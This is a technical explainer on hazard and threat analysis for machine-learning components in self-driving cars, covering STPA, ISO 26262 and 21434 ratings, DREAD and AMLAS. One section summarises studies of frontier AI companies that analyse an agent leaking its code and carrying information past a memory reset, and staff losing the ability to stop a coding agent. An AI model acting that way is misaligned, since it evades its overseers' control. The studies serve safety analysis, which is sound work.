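**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the command "brake to a stop", they give:

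| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| not given | UCA-1: the decision module does not give the brake command when the car approaches a stop sign that applies to it [H-1] |
| given | UCA-2: the decision module gives the brake command when no sign or obstacle requires it [H-2] |
| too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: the decision module gives the brake command after the car has come closer to the stop line than its stopping distance [H-1] |
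| stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: the decision module ends the brake command before the car has stopped at the line [H-1] |

Each entry names a controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to describe the real situation. "When the database contains no sign" would be wrong, because that is a possible cause and belongs in the next step.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four types, which include subtypes such as braking too weakly, are provably complete. But the analyst still has to think of the contexts, and someone in a warm country could fill in the whole table without considering snow. STPA is also a worst-case method, so the team can't delete UCA-1 just because a driver might brake.

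**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The team now asks why each unsafe control action might happen. It also asks how a correct command might have no effect, for instance because the brakes respond late. For UCA-3, the reasons include:

- The detector finds the sign late because low sun hides it at long range.
- The database places the sign too far ahead.
- The decision module calculates the stopping distance for a dry road.
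- The database waits for several matching detections before it accepts a sign.

The last scenario involves no fault. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames a second and the database accepts a sign only after five detections in a row. Designers often add such a waiting rule to filter out false signs, which helps to prevent H-2. On packed snow at 70 km/h, the car has just under 0.9 seconds between the 80-metre mark and the last point at which it can brake in time. If low sun hides the sign in the first three frames, the database accepts it after 0.8 seconds. That leaves less than a tenth of a second for the decision module and the brakes to act, and the car will probably cross the line.

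On this approach the detector would still find the sign in about 96% of frames within 80 metres, because the car spends most of the approach braking. It would therefore meet R-2, which requires 95%.

Inverting UCA-3 gives a constraint on the decision module, and the scenario gives another on the car:

- C-1: the decision module must give the brake command before the distance to the stop line falls below the car's stopping distance on the current road surface [UCA-3].
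- C-2: the car must drive slowly enough to confirm a stop sign and stop for it within the distance at which it can detect one [UCA-3].

At 50 km/h on the same snow, the car needs only 32 metres to stop and has about 3.5 seconds to confirm the sign. The designers could instead extend the detector's range, or let the database accept a sign after fewer detections. Accepting signs sooner would let more false ones through, so the team would have to revisit UCA-2.

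Beginners often get stuck on loss scenarios because step 4 is more open-ended than the table in step 3. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, intended to guide new analysts and let reviewers look for gaps.

### Adapting STPA to learned controllers

The stop-sign detector only supplies information, but some learned components give commands. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. This may produce a single network that turns sensor readings directly into movement commands, so the analyst has no separate modules to draw in step 2.

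In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the mission into phases. They train the network on the whole task, then test each phase separately while varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay. They look for unsafe control actions in the recorded movements and use what they find to set operating limits or change the training.

Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They report tests of the obstacle-avoidance phase at five wind speeds:

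| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Three trees close together reduced success to 90% even without wind. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training.

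That conclusion is too generous. The paper describes 20 flights for each scenario whose paths it plots. If there were also 20 flights at 4.5 m/s, one failed, and the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Even in calm air, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in flights that counted as successes. The paper lists breaking that minimum separation as a hazard, so the 100% result includes hazardous flights. The researchers changed the reward and added windy training stages, but left the results for later work. Phased testing is still sensible for a car with one network from camera to steering. Its team could separately test approaching the junction, stopping and pulling away.

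Other researchers have applied STPA to companies that develop frontier AI, where the "encompassing system" includes staff and procedures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a published safety case for a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak its code. The controllers include people, monitoring models and the software that connects them. The unsafe control actions include a team shutting the agent down too late after an attempted leak, and the agent using stored files to carry information past a memory reset.

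Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss and recommends it as a complement to model evaluations. The demonstration explores a few unsafe control actions in depth, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it finds. It also departs from the handbook by listing 18 hazards and by naming the agent in the main one, although the system under analysis is the whole company.

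In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods to study a similar setting. They reconstructed a generic AI company from public documents and asked how its staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop a coding agent's changes. They rejected FMEA because it lists failures of individual components, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined processes with a clear intention. Those objections are weaker for the stop-sign car, whose parts and data flows are fairly well defined.

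With STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could come too late if approval was slow or the monitoring signal waited in a queue. They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm, and found that the company could upgrade the agent overnight but leave its monitors calibrated for the old version. A third method, which checks a planned organisation for missing responsibilities, showed that public frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's use but nobody with matching authority to restrict it.

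The upgrade problem could easily occur in the car. Suppose the old detector gave a faded stop sign a confidence score of 0.8, the new one gives it 0.6, and the database still discards everything below 0.7. The car no longer stops at that sign, even though the new detector may be better on average. An STPA analyst can find this hazard only by treating the development team as a controller and asking when releasing new weights would be unsafe.

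Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they present their scenarios as candidates, without claiming that these occur in practice. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, which makes a long list easier to produce but doesn't ensure that it is complete. They also expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources.

### Searching for triggering conditions

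"Low sun" appears as a cause in both the FMEA and the STPA only because somebody thought of it. ISO 21448 calls for a more deliberate search. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the team first specifies the system, then looks systematically for insufficiencies in its specification or implementation and for the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, the team changes the system or restricts its use. The team must also monitor the system in the field.

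The search usually begins with what people already know. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) includes passages of the standard that mention known insufficiencies and triggering conditions, lessons learned, and foreseeable misuse. A driver who sticks a parking permit in front of the camera would be an example of misuse. The passages also distinguish an insufficiency that can cause dangerous behaviour alone from one that does so only in combination with others. The late detection on snow is the second kind, because it would not have been dangerous with a slower car or a quicker database.

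The team can then start from a known weakness and look for conditions that would expose it. If the detector does badly when a sign covers few pixels, the team lists what could reduce the number of usable pixels, such as distance, resizing, a branch across the sign or spray from a lorry.

The analysis can also start from the operational design domain (ODD). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a sequence from the ODD to triggering conditions, then to scenarios and concrete tests whose pass criteria depend on how the vehicle responds. For the stop-sign car, one test might combine a faded sign, a wet lens and the sun just above the horizon behind the sign, and the car would pass if it stopped before the line.

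The number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of light, four of weather, four states of the sign and three of the lens make 240. A team can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer tests, though it needs at least 20. Those tests would include low sun with a wet lens, but they might not include both together with a faded sign. The team should add the larger combinations that its engineers or its field images suggest.

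Simulation can cover more combinations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) generates layouts automatically and runs them in a simulator. It counts a layout as a triggering condition if the system breaks a safety constraint at any point in the run. The layouts use a simplified grid of positions instead of realistic images, which suits hazards such as blocked views, clutter and narrow passages. The grid seems much less suited to finding hazards such as glare or faded paint, which depend on the camera image.

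Analysts also have to separate triggering conditions from faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but some cases involve both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a cracked lens that lets moisture in and fogs up. If the safety team treats the fog as weather and the hardware team treats the crack as cosmetic, neither may record the hazard. Listing both causes in one row avoids this problem.

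### Effort, knowledge and reach

| | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | failures of each part | deviations in each flow or function | losses, hazards and commands |
| Main effort | finding causes for every failure mode | team meetings about every flow and guide word | drawing the control structure and writing loss scenarios |
| Knowledge needed | how the detector fails | what each flow should contain, and how people build and run the system | who commands what, and on what feedback |
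| Finds best | missed, false and misplaced signs | late, partial or excessive data | hazards from timing, interactions and people's decisions |
| Easily misses | correct outputs that are hazardous | mistakes in the intended design, and flows missing from the diagram | which particular images the detector gets wrong |

HAZOP's workload is the easiest to predict. The chain from camera to brakes has five flows, so six guide words give 30 questions before the team turns to data collection and training. An FMEA needs fewer people, but it depends heavily on someone who knows the detector's errors well. STPA at first requires less knowledge of neural networks and more knowledge of the whole car.

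STPA probably takes beginners the longest. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared it with FMEA and fault trees in an experiment with 21 students. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts more time. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. Mylius cites an STPA pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, and the pilot concerned service reliability rather than a learned component.

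Direct comparisons on cars are of limited help. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applied all four to automatic emergency braking, but evaluated them with a model of technology acceptance, which concerns whether people would adopt a method and reveals little about how many hazards it finds.

Analysts often use more than one procedure. Waymo (2020), which operates driverless cars, lists FMEA and STPA among its techniques and values STPA for hazards from interactions between components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* combines STPA with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. The researchers used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for interactions with the patient and radiographer. Many of the hazards they found came from poor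 timing, premature actions or people misreading the robot's state, rather than from a broken component.

A short STPA is a sensible first step for the stop-sign car because it covers the car's speed, the database's waiting rule and the detector's range together. The team can then apply HAZOP to the feedback path from camera to decision module, including the development stages that feed it. FMEA is best kept for the detector, where the team already has error data, and the search for triggering conditions can fill in the FMEA's causes column. If time is short, the team could leave out the HAZOP questions about the inside of the network, since it can often address the same problem through the database or the car's speed.

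## Ranking the risks and joining the safety and security lists

The stop-sign team now has nine threats, two hazards and a long list of causes, and it has to decide which to deal with first. STPA has no step for ranking risks, so *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) recommends feeding STPA's results into the risk assessment in ISO 26262, which does rank them. Threats are rated under a different scheme, in ISO/SAE 21434. The two schemes largely agree on how to rate injuries, but they treat likelihood differently, so the team can't sort both lists by one score.

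### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazard in each relevant driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly avoid the harm.

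The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strict the development process has to be. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

H-1, in which the car enters a junction without stopping at its stop sign, would probably get the highest rating on every scale. A side-on collision can kill, cars meet stop signs on most journeys, and a driver on the crossing road has little time to react. The ratings add up to 10, which is ASIL D. H-2, in which the car brakes hard for no reason, might be S2, E4 and C2 on a town road, because the driver behind can usually stop. Those ratings add up to 8, which is ASIL B. On a faster road the severity could rise to S3 and the level to ASIL C. A hazard takes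 the highest level it reaches in any situation, so H-2 would be ASIL C.

None of the three scales measures how often the detector fails. Exposure counts junctions with stop signs, whether or not the detector misses the signs. Improving the detector therefore doesn't lower the ASIL of H-1, though it may help the team meet the requirements for that ASIL.

### Impact and attack feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 has analysts rate the impact of a threat as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They then rate the feasibility of the attack from very low to high, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* both describe the standard's example matrix. Its two upper rows are:

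| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The standard leaves open how to rate feasibility but gives three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for the time an attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and the attacker's window of opportunity. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low.

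The sticker attack (T-1) shows how much the total depends on the attacker the analyst has in mind:

| Factor | First attacker | Someone who follows a published recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
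| Total | 23: low | 4: high |

With severe impact, the risk value is 3 for the first attacker and 5 for the second. Nothing about the car has changed.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* found the same problem in attacks on car electronics. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software, could get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether someone had already published the method and who had access to the chip. The scale exaggerates such differences, because an attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time and one that takes up to six months scores 17.

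The standard's other two example methods have the opposite fault: they give every attack that needs physical access a very low rating, however weak the design. T-1 is hard to rate with these methods because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. If the analyst counts that as physical access, the risk value is 2. If the analyst treats the attacker as only near the car, the simplest method gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

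Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure risk for machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. They use four values, which the analyst has to interpret separately. The stop-sign team could similarly record all five factors, so that a reviewer can see which one to change when someone publishes instructions for the attack.

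Analysts can also leave feasibility out. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) rates 37 threats on impact alone, because feasibility depends on details of each site that a general method can't cover. This is cautious, but it would give every threat that could lead to a fatal crash the same rating, so it wouldn't help the team choose between T-1 and a backdoor. A better compromise may be the rule that *Automotive Hardware Attacks* proposes for chips, which is to assume a design can't resist an attack until there is evidence that it can. The team would then rate T-1 as though the detector had no resistance to stickers until it had tested the detector against them. The low success rate that Wang and colleagues measured on four commercial cars wouldn't count as evidence, because those cars had other detectors.

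### Why an accident rate doesn't apply to an attacker

Because an attacker can choose the conditions, the detector's average failure rate can greatly understate the chance that an attack succeeds.

Suppose low sun and a wet lens coincide on one approach in a thousand, and the detector then misses one sign in ten. On all other approaches it misses one in 100,000, so overall it misses about one in 9,000. An attacker who waits for low sun and a wet lens can exploit the one-in-ten miss rate without putting any stickers on the sign.

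Exposure ratings have the same weakness. An analyst who rated H-1 only for low sun with a wet lens might assign it E1, lowering the level from D to A. That is reasonable for weather, but it doesn't account for an attacker who chooses when to act.

Multiplying failure rates can understate the risk from an attacker. If the camera and a map of known stop signs each fail independently at one junction in a thousand, both fail at one in a million. But an attacker who looks for a junction missing from the map has to defeat only the camera.

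Car electronics provide some direct evidence of this. Some safety processors run the same program on two cores in step and compare the results, which catches most random faults. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites work showing that processors of this kind, certified to ASIL D, are still susceptible to faults that an attacker causes. Equipment for the simplest such attacks costs tens of dollars.

### DREAD and other scores

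Teams outside the car industry often use simpler scores. DREAD, which came out of Microsoft's early security work, rates each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and the average is the threat's score. Mauri and Damiani used it in their solar-plant case:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
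|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing the source of training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risk. If a second analyst gave spoofing 7 for damage instead of 5, the first two would tie. Mauri and Damiani write that DREAD is no longer recommended for use on its own, because such subjective ratings can give inconsistent results. They use it only for a quick first assessment.

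Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* gives a longer list of faults. Raters have no shared idea of what separates a 6 from a 7, yet a team may decide to fix everything above 6.5. Discoverability can also go from 1 to 10 overnight when someone publishes the flaw. Publication would raise the discoverability of the tampering threat in the second row from 5 to 10 and its average to 5.4, putting it at the top of the table. Averaging also hides extremes. A threat that scored 10 for damage and 2 for everything else would average 3.6, lower than any of the three threats in the table.

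Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat-modelling process when he wrote *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, says in that paper that DREAD can make a risk assessment look algorithmic when it isn't. Microsoft switched to "bug bars", which are tables of criteria for assigning a flaw to a severity class. These leave less room for argument about numbers, although Mauri and Damiani find them hard to explain to people without security expertise.

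Multiplying scores also has problems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, and they count a product of 5 or less as low risk. They give poisoning a model's weights as an example of an attack with likelihood 1, because it takes significant resources and no public tools exist for it. Such an attack can score at most 5, so a tampered base network (T-5) could be rated low risk even though it would affect every car. The researchers accept that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and plan a study with several assessors.

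### A ranking in money

Some teams prefer to rank risks by expected cost. ThreatFinderAI, the program that looks up threats from a diagram, can estimate this cost by simulation. Von der Assen and colleagues tried it with a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The experts estimated ranges for the frequency and size of each kind of loss, with a confidence level for each range. The program modelled the sizes with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses, and the number of losses with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. It then drew 100,000 random outcomes and reported an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic total.

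A hand calculation gives very different totals. The "rough average" column below multiplies the midpoint of each range of counts by the average loss. Amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Loss over ten years | Events | Size of each | Rough average total | Reported middle | Reported pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection fines | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
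| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 630,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 120,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

If fines follow a log-normal distribution with 90% of values between 10,000 and 100,000, the average fine is about 40,000. An average of one fine in ten years would therefore cost about 40,000 over the decade. The median total should be lower, around 24,000, because more than a third of the simulated decades would have no fine. Even an average of two fines, the top of the experts' range, would cost only about 81,000.

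The pessimistic totals are stranger. Two fines of 100,000 make 200,000, but the program's figure is higher, even though one outcome in five is supposed to exceed it. The other two rows have the same problem. A total of 582,141 would require at least two legal disputes, but the experts' upper estimate was one.

The most likely source of the gap is the step that turns a range of counts into a Poisson average, for which the paper gives no formula. All three reported figures for fines would fit an average of about four fines in ten years, twice the experts' maximum. The figures may also come from a run with different inputs. A mix-up between years and decades doesn't explain them. The paper calls the losses "annualized", but an annual figure for fines should be about 4,000, which makes the gap wider. If the program had treated the counts as yearly and added up ten years, the average loss would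 be about 400,000, which is too high. The source code is public, so someone could check.

The three risks rank in the same order either way, so the law firm would still have worried most about losing customers. But it might have bought too much insurance or rejected the system because the amounts were roughly two to three and a half times too large. Von der Assen and colleagues say that nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks are lacking, but the arithmetic can be checked without those data. Multiplying the largest count by the largest loss takes a minute, and a pessimistic total above that figure is a reason to check the calculation. Running 100,000 simulations doesn't help if the program converts the inputs wrongly, and a result like 139,647 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it.

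The stop-sign team could rank the theft of its detector's weights (T-7) in monetary terms. The ISO scales suit H-1 better, because ranking it in monetary terms would require the team to put a price on a life.

### Entering attacks as causes of hazards

The simplest way to join the two lists is to treat each attack that could hurt someone as another cause of a hazard. The causes of H-1 would then include both a weathered stop sign and a stop sign with stickers (T-1). Both lead to the same collision, so the team rates the harm once. The schemes allow this because, as Marques and colleagues note, ISO/SAE 21434 derives its impact criteria from ISO 26262. Mauri and Damiani suggest a similar approach for STRIDE-AI, in which a threat is rated at least as severe as any failure mode linked to it.

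Likelihood needs separate columns for safety and security because no formula converts between the weathered sign's exposure rating and the sticker's feasibility rating. If several attacks lead to the hazard, the team can use the rating of the most feasible one, following the standard's example for competing attack paths.

Putting the two causes side by side also shows which requirements serve both:

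| Requirement | Weathered sign | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops where its map shows a stop sign, even if the camera finds none | helps | helps, unless the attacker picks a junction missing from the map |
| The car detects crossing traffic and acts to avoid a collision | helps | helps |
| The detector finds faded signs at a stated rate | helps | may help a little |
| The detector finds signs with stickers at a stated rate (R-1) | may help a little | helps |
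| Only named staff can read the detector's results for each road and weather condition | no effect | makes the attack harder to plan |

The measures in the first two rows are probably the best use of money, because they work whatever has happened to the sign. The third and fourth rows look alike but need separate tests. Fading removes contrast more or less at random, while an attacker designs stickers to mislead the network, so a detector that copes with one may fail on the other.

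Theft of the weights (T-7) and recovery of the training photographs (T-8) have no hazard to link to, so they stay on the security list with a financial or privacy rating. A team that kept only the hazard record would have no record of them.

### Combined methods

Several methods combine safety and security analysis from the start. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) sorts them into two groups. SAHARA and FMVEA extend existing safety techniques to security, and FMVEA adds vulnerabilities to FMEA. STPA-Sec and CHASSIS start from the whole system and focus more on how its parts interact.

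*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes SAHARA as a structured brainstorm like HAZOP with extra guide words for security. A team that has already applied "no", "more" and "late" to the flow of detections could add a word such as "forged" and ask what would happen if someone sent the object database a sign the detector never saw. This should be the easiest extension for a team that knows HAZOP.

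STPA-Sec keeps the steps of STPA but also considers deliberate causes. When the stop-sign team asks why the brake command might come too late, its answers would include both low sun and an attacker flooding the tracker with false detections (T-6). The method is probably weakest on threats that don't change any command, such as copying the weights. An analyst will find that threat only if the list of losses includes stolen designs. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds data flows to the method.

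The third option is to run two analyses in parallel and share the hazard record. Each team keeps its own method and standard, but the two teams agree on the wording and severity of H-1 and H-2, and each sees the causes and safeguards the other enters. The paired analyses by Pavlitska and colleagues came close to this.

There is little evidence on which option finds more hazards or costs less. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* cites a 2016 automotive case study in which STPA-Sec had significant limitations. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* describes a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA-Sec was stronger on people and organisations, while CHASSIS followed information flows and examined an attacker's possible actions more closely. Neither result helps a manager estimate how many weeks the work will take. The main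 demand may be for expertise. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* found that turning STPA's results into ISO 26262's safety concept takes high expertise in both methods, even without adding security.

The stop-sign team already has both lists, so a shared record is the sensible choice. A team starting from nothing, with only a few people to cover both safety and security, might do better with SAHARA or STPA-Sec.

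### When a security safeguard creates a hazard

A shared record also helps because a safeguard against attack can itself hurt someone. In a case reported to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2016, a computer monitoring a patient during heart catheterisation went blank because antivirus software was running an hourly scan. Staff waited about five minutes for it to restart while the patient lay sedated. The manufacturer had instructed hospitals to exclude the patient data files from scans. Excluding them removes the hazard but leaves the files unscanned, so the hospital needs another way to protect them.

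Something similar could happen in the car. The security team might have the object database reject any message without a valid digital signature, to stop forged detections. If a garage replaces the camera unit and doesn't install the right key, the database will reject every genuine stop-sign detection, and the car may drive through the junction. The security team would see a safeguard working as designed. In the shared record, "the database rejects genuine detections" would appear as a new cause of H-1, and the safety team could ask that the car not drive itself until the keys match.

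## Turning hazards and threats into testable requirements

The stop-sign team has ranked the hazards and threats in the order it should deal with them, and now needs a requirement for each one that a tester can check. For conventional parts, one sentence in a standard pattern is often enough. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a car that steers itself along the centre of a motorway lane: when lane markings are visible, the lane detector must output the positions it has detected.

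A tester can't check this requirement on a learned model. It doesn't define "visible", and two people may disagree about whether worn paint on a wet road counts. A detector that puts the lane in the wrong place still satisfies the requirement, because it has output what it detected. Changing the wording to "detect lane markings when visible" doesn't help, because every learned detector misses some frames, and a single miss would count as a failure.

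### What a usable requirement states

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with these main elements:

| Element | What it states | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | where in the ODD the requirement applies | dry US motorway in daylight |
| Metric | what the tester measures | error in the car's estimated distance from the lane centre |
| Threshold | the limit on that measurement | 0.66 m |
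| Number of inputs | how many frames the limit covers | exceeded for at most 143 consecutive frames |
| Failure probability | how often the component may break the limit | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | how sure the evidence must make the team | 95% |

The context and confidence in the last column are illustrative, and the other entries come from the case study. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe confidence loosely, as how often the condition has to hold, and leave it for later work. The ordinary statistical meaning is more useful to a tester. Suppose a detector needs an accuracy of at least 0.889 and classifies 895 of 1,000 independent test frames correctly. Its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 0.879, so the team can't claim with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. If it had scored the same 89.5% on 10,000 frames, they just could.

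### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for carrying hazards of the whole product down to requirements on a model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: the team decides which of the product's safety requirements the ML component has to help meet.
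2. Requirements: the team translates these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data: the team specifies, collects and checks the training and test data.
4. Learning: developers train the model.
5. Verification: testers check it on data the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: the team checks it inside the real system.

At each stage the team also fills in part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a stop-sign detector through the stages. R-2, the 95% detection requirement, belongs to the first stage.

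The second stage must produce both performance and robustness requirements. A performance requirement might be to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, and a robustness requirement might be to maintain that accuracy across a stated range of lighting. Both must concern outputs that the safety analysis has linked to a hazard, because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a model can meet a single measure and still behave in unintended ways.

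The team then validates the requirements. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

Parts of the product other than the model can help control hazards. Hong and colleagues invert each hazard into a constraint, as STPA does, and then look for safeguards that prevent the hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. AMLAS likewise allows less strict requirements on the model if a component that doesn't use machine learning provides a backup.

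AMLAS gives less help with choosing the numbers. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, note that it gives no detailed technique for writing ML safety requirements or showing that they trace to the system's. *The missing link* gives an example from an earlier safety-case template, whose sample claims were that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template did not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. AMLAS also assumes that the earlier hazard analysis was correct, so any hazard missed there will also be missing from the model's requirements. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which people label the training data, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*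 (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning.

### The lane-centring case

Shahbeigi and colleagues try to supply the missing connection for the lane-centring car. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 m/s (about 110 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A lane tracker uses the detected markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre. When the detector finds no markings, the tracker extrapolates from earlier frames.

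| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | lateral error exceeds 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | extrapolates for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | goes fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
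| Model | mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

The upper rows are easy to follow. A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves it 0.29 metres inside the lane. The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds. The car travels about 44 metres in that time. The paper also links each requirement to a written justification, so a reviewer can find the steps that need checking.

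The weak step is from the detector to the model. A detector could miss every marking for 1.5 seconds in every 18 and otherwise be perfect. Its accuracy and recall would both be about 0.917 and its precision would be 1, so it would meet all three thresholds, but it would break the 94-frame limit 200 times an hour. The simulation that AMLAS recommends for validating requirements would probably reveal this, but Shahbeigi and colleagues report no such simulation.

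### How long errors last

The hazard depends on the order of a detector's errors, which accuracy doesn't measure. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If frames failed independently, a detector that got 86% of them wrong would meet that bound, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a detector would be unacceptable in a car, so the independence assumption can't be right.

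Errors persist because successive frames look alike, so the paper models a failure probability that grows by 5% with each frame. It concludes that the initial error rate must be below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. It then sets a "practical lower bound" on accuracy of 0.889, which permits four times as many errors. It justifies this by citing safeguards elsewhere in the car and offline test results, but doesn't say how much either contributes.

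The figure of 0.973 isn't reliable either. The paper doesn't print its equation, but multiplying 143 terms that start at 0.027 and grow by 5% each time reproduces the result. Those terms are meant to be probabilities, yet they exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is about 28. If they are capped at 1, the same model allows an error rate of about 24%, or an accuracy of 0.76, which the chosen 0.889 easily exceeds. But the paper gives no measurement to support the 5% growth, so this doesn't show that 0.889 is safe.

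A simpler model shows how much depends on persistence. Suppose that after a wrong frame the next one is also wrong with a fixed probability. The table gives the chance that 143 frames in a row are all wrong:

| Chance that an error carries over to the next frame | Average length of a run of errors | Accuracy 0.889 | Accuracy 0.973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no more than for any other frame | about 1 frame | below 10⁻¹³⁶ | below 10⁻²²⁴ |
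| 90% | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 95% | 0.2 seconds | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 1 second | 3 × 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻³ |

In the last three rows, raising the accuracy from 0.889 to 0.973 makes a long failure about four times rarer. Shortening the average run of errors from a second to a tenth of a second makes such a failure hundreds of thousands of times rarer. Only the first row meets the bound of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, but spray from a lorry can easily hide lane markings for a second.

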